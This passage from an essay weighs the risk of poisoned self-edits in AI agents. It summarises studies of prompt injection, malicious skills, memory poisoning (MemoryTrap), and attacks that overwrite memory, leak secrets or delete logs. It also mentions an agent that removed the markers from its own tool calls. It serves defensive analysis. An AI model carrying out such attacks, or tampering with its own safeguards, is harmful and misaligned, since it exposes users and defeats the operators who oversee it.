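Suppose a clean edit gains the operator b, a poisoned one costs L, and the chance of poison is p. Rejecting the edit gains and costs nothing. Accepting it is worthwhile on average only if

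(1 − p)b − pL > 0, which means p < b / (b + L)

The table sets b to 1 and assumes that 0.16% of skills are malicious. That rate comes from a marketplace audit by Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. The losses are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Loss from a poisoned edit | Highest acceptable chance of poison | Average result per edit at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|
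| 10,000 | 0.01% | −15.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −0.6 |
| 100 | 0.99% | +0.8 |
| 10 | 9.1% | +1.0 |

If the potential loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a skill picked at random from that collection isn't worth installing. It becomes worth installing once the loss drops below about 626 times the benefit, so the argument against installing it applies to agents that handle payments or credentials, but hardly at all to one that formats meeting notes.

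Containment reduces the loss, L. If a poisoned rule can only propose a payment that a person must confirm, the loss might fall from 1,000 to 100, and the same skill becomes worth accepting. An operator who limits the damage can therefore justify learning from more sources.

A filter lowers p. A scanner that caught half of the malicious skills would reduce it to 0.08%, just under the limit for a loss of 1,000. But the catch rate is hard to know. In tests by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the malicious skills from ClawHub but only 21.6% of a more varied set. The first catch rate would lower p to about 0.02% and the second only to 0.13%, so an operator would make opposite decisions depending on which attacks they expect. An attacker can also study a scanner and write skills that evade it, but a spending limit would still hold against those skills, provided that the agent can't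 change it.

Operators rarely have good figures for either kind of control. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. Only 278 of those links (42%) had been tested directly, and strong protection was uncommon.

The chance of poison in a marketplace also depends on when and how someone chooses a skill. According to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a non-profit security foundation, five of the seven most downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware at the height of the infection. Someone who chose by popularity that week faced a chance far higher than 0.16%. For edits that an agent learns from experience, p is unknown.

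Small risks also add up. An agent that installed 1,000 random skills from Liu and colleagues' collection would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one confirmed malicious skill (1 − 0.9984¹⁰⁰⁰). At that scale, an operator has to plan for poisoned edits getting through.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply the same presumption to the language model itself. An operating system has to stay secure even if one of its users falls for a phishing email. In their analogy, the model is that user, tools are the requests a program makes to the system, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel, the core that decides which requests to carry out.

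Many current agents have no such division. The model, tools, memory and file access all run with the same privileges, and some security rules are sentences in the prompt, which later text can override.

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents with 16 attacks. In 11 of them, the attacker could only send the agent messages, and in the other five, the attacker supplied a skill. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset between tests, and a monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

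| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small code base | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Nanobot resisted a larger share of the applicable attacks than IronClaw, which was built for security. But the researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default and gives tools a restricted environment to run in. They ran the other three agents close to their default settings.

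Sandboxing explains much of the variation. Nanobot blocked all five attacks in the sandboxing category, which included rewriting the agent's code and stealing stored credentials, while OpenClaw blocked none. IronClaw blocked four, but the remaining gap let an attacker change its configuration.

The attack closest to a poisoned self-edit used a skill's script to overwrite the agent's memory files. It worked on all three agents it applied to. Two other attacks worked on every agent tested. One got the agent to reveal one user's secret to another, and the other got it to message a stranger.

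These tests ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and Pirch and colleagues repeated them on two of the agents with other models. With GPT-5.5, six attacks succeeded against IronClaw instead of seven, and five succeeded against OpenClaw instead of 16. The researchers concluded that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw result but not the OpenClaw one. They mostly didn't adapt the attacks to the new models, and they expect that better-crafted ones would have succeeded more often. Even so, a careful model evidently gives an unprotected agent some protection, which its operator loses by switching to a more compliant one.

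### Tying authority to consequences

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which doesn't need to read private email. OWASP recommends rejecting any skill that doesn't declare the files, network addresses and tools it uses, giving each skill its own credentials, and enforcing the declaration while the skill runs.

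A self-editing agent complicates this, because the evolver that writes a skill would also write its permission declaration. A poisoned batch could then lead the evolver to add a harmful step and request more access along with it. A safer default would be for the software around the agent to set permissions and give each new skill only the access that the tasks it came from required.

Even that wouldn't stop the invoice attack, because the agent's permission to edit the workbook already lets it change account numbers. Permissions have to depend on what an edit would do instead of which tool makes it, so that the agent may correct a date by itself but needs confirmation to change where money goes. Someone who knows the business well enough has to decide which edits need confirmation, since no general-purpose agent comes with those rules.

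### Keeping instructions apart from data

Modern processors can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing stored there runs as code, but agents have no equivalent. Pirch and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. All four agents in their study mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. The researchers recommend labelling untrusted text with its source, tracking it as the agent processes it, and checking each tool call against a policy outside the model.

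CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach furthest. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call any tools, extracts values from untrusted material, such as an email. Text in the email can therefore change a value the program uses but can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before each tool call.

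This protects an agent during a single task but helps less with learning, for two reasons. First, CaMeL trusts the user's request, and in a shared system the attacker may be a user. Second, promotion itself turns data into instructions. An operator can deny the evolver all tools, so that a sentence in a trajectory can't make it send an email. But the evolver still has to draw rules from trajectories, and it can produce a poisoned rule in the normal course of doing so.

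Li and colleagues see a similar problem in published skills, which consist entirely of instructions and so have no boundary between instructions and data to enforce. An operator can still have the software treat any skill derived from untrusted trajectories as untrusted, and apply stricter checks to any tool call it leads to. This requires a record of which trajectories each skill came from, which must be preserved when the evolver summarises them.

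### Safeguards, other users and approval

An operator can't rely on safeguards that the agent can edit, including spending limits, sandbox settings, the tests that an edit must pass, and the logs. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its own tool calls did so without any attacker. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, an attacker who could only send messages deleted log contents on three of the four agents, which would also destroy the evidence needed to trace a poisoned skill. NemoClaw, which keeps its configuration in a sealed container image, resisted the attack that changed IronClaw's settings.

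OWASP recommends closer review of any skill that asks to write to the agent's memory or identity files. A complete ban isn't practical, because an agent has to update its memory to learn. But the agent seldom has a legitimate reason to change spending limits or gates during a task, so an operator can block it from changing them with little downside.

Isolating users from one another requires a separate workspace and session history for each person. Each learned edit would also stay in the account that produced it until somebody approves it for others. The rule in the invoice attack would then affect only the attacker's own requests. However, users would no longer benefit immediately from one another's experience, which is the main attraction of SkillClaw.

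People then only have to approve increases in authority, such as sharing one account's skill with every account, adding a new tool or raising a payment limit. These are far less frequent than edits, and a reviewer can judge each one.

### What agencies, standards bodies and companies recommend

The broadest official statement is the joint guidance that six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian edition is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Until methods for securing and evaluating agents mature, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by the AI company TinyFish). They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and,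 according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, keeping human approval for high-impact actions.

The agencies' advice to favour containment and reversibility is close to treating every input as hostile by default. But they wrote it for agents in general, so an operator has to work out what "reversible" means for a skill that twenty later skills derive from. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports later Australian advice that autonomy should increase only as assurance matures. Applied to self-editing, that advice would let an agent learn freely in a narrow job before it learns in a sensitive one.

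OWASP comes closest to addressing stored edits. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists memory and context poisoning as a separate category. Its controls for another category, agent goal hijacking, include treating all natural-language inputs as untrusted. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* describes these inputs as user text, documents, retrieved content, emails, calendar entries and messages from other agents. The list doesn't include scores or the agent's own trajectories, the two inputs that matter most to an evolver.

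OWASP's separate list for skills recommends that companies require human approval for every skill update and freeze skills in live systems. The scenarios behind these rules involve hostile publishers and stolen accounts, but taken literally, the rules would also stop an agent from improving its own skills in use. For Hermes Agent, the milder rule, human approval, would mean switching on its approval setting. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a declaration that denies network access unless a policy makes an exception, and requires a signature before a skill goes into production. A genuine signature doesn't make a skill's contents safe, just as it doesn't for poisoned memories that an agent signs itself.

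MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, which catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems but doesn't set rules. The security company Zenity helped add 14 entries on agents, including one for poisoning an agent's context. In its investigation of OpenClaw incidents, MITRE (2026) found that changing an agent's configuration was one of the common techniques. Chen, Denis and colleagues could match each of their attacks on an agent's own files to ATLAS entries, but those entries cover broader kinds of poisoning and don't specifically address state that the agent is allowed to edit.

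Li and colleagues quote Anthropic's advice to "only install Skills from trusted sources". This advice relies on trusting the source, and it doesn't help with a skill that the agent wrote itself. Since skills first appeared, Anthropic has gone beyond this advice by adding optional modes that isolate Claude Code from files and the network.

Anthropic also reduced the authority of Claude Code's memory after Cisco reported an attack called MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how it worked. A developer copied a software project and let the agent help with it. The agent suggested installing some missing packages, and the developer agreed. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's memory, global settings and system prompt, where it affected other projects and survived restarts. Anthropic's fix removed user memories from the system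 prompt. The content could presumably still enter memory but no longer had the system prompt's authority, so the fix is containment in the sense used here.

According to OWASP, Microsoft's security team warned in February 2026 that OpenClaw "should be treated as untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and didn't belong on an ordinary work computer.

### Lost learning and the cost of restrictions

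Strict rules make an agent learn less, a drawback of both the signed quarantine and SafeEvolve. If an operator treats every lesson as an attack, the agent may never edit itself.

The presumption limits how much authority a lesson gets, and an agent can use a lesson without giving it much. For example, an agent can use a new skill from the first day in one account with no access to payments. This answers the objection well for lessons about how to do a job, such as a better way to parse a table, but badly for lessons that are useful only with wider authority, such as which refunds to grant without asking. For a personal assistant that handles nothing sensitive, the objection holds, because L is small and the threshold is high.

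Restrictions can also discourage people from using a product. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. A plugin could perform only the operations it had declared, ran on its provider's servers and had to pass a review. Plugins were safer by design than skills on every point that both formats specify. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because plugins couldn't express multi-step procedures, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills, which have none of those limits, spread quickly.

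Pirch and colleagues answer that much of the protection already exists. Each of the four agents they studied had some of the standard mechanisms, and combining them would improve security without new research. That is a fair point about sandboxes and network limits, which other software has used for decades. But they didn't measure how much useful work the more restricted agents could still do, and they found that running an agent securely takes detailed knowledge that an average user can't be expected to have. The objection that these protections are too burdensome is therefore weak for a company with a security team and strong for someone running an agent at home, unless the safe settings are the defaults.

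### Review fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit both this approval fatigue and users' habit of granting broad access. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list a related risk, that a person approves something harmful because the agent explained it confidently. The developer in the MemoryTrap case did review the request and had no reason to refuse it.

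The rarity of attacks makes this worse. If one edit in 626 were poisoned, a reviewer who read 50 a day would see one about every two and a half working weeks. Few people stay alert for that long. In Yi and colleagues' study, graduate students judged edits little better than chance when they saw only the changed text.

This seems to be a decisive argument against having a person approve every edit. It also counts against OWASP's rule for skill updates if an agent updates its skills daily. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval only for edits that increase the agent's authority, but that rule depends on software that can recognise an increase. Without such software, the reviewer has to find the one line that matters in a long skill, which people do badly.

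### A short record of attacks on learning loops

Nearly all the documented attacks on real users' agents came through marketplaces, software packages or prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security cited vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breaches for nearly every category of risk, whereas the previous year's review listed plausible threats. One incident involved LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models. In March 2026, a backdoored version got nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours it was on a public package index. This ordinary supply-chain attack didn't depend on an agent learning anything.

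By contrast, the successful attacks on evolvers all took place in research tests. The closest case in public use is the promotional prompts that Microsoft found companies planting in assistants' memories. The marketplace rate used for p in the threshold therefore comes from a different kind of attack, and the true rate for learned edits may be much lower. If every contributor is a known employee and the chance of poison is one in 10,000, accepting an edit is worthwhile even with a loss of 1,000.

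Defenders of the stricter view can answer that attackers have had few targets, because few systems yet pool many strangers' experience, and that publishing a malicious skill is easier than poisoning that experience. A successful attack on such a system would also be hard to notice, since the agent keeps completing its tasks. These are reasons to expect few recorded attacks whether or not the danger is real, so the short record is weak evidence either way.

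Such a record can change quickly. The first code for OpenClaw appeared on 24 November 2025, and by OWASP's account the ClawHavoc campaign was under way in January. An operator who waits for the first confirmed attack on a learning loop may have similarly little warning. Some precautions take little enough effort to be worth taking before then, such as keeping spending limits out of the agent's reach and saving old versions of the skill library. Human review of every edit takes a lot of work, and it is hard to justify on present evidence for an agent that learns only from people its operator knows.
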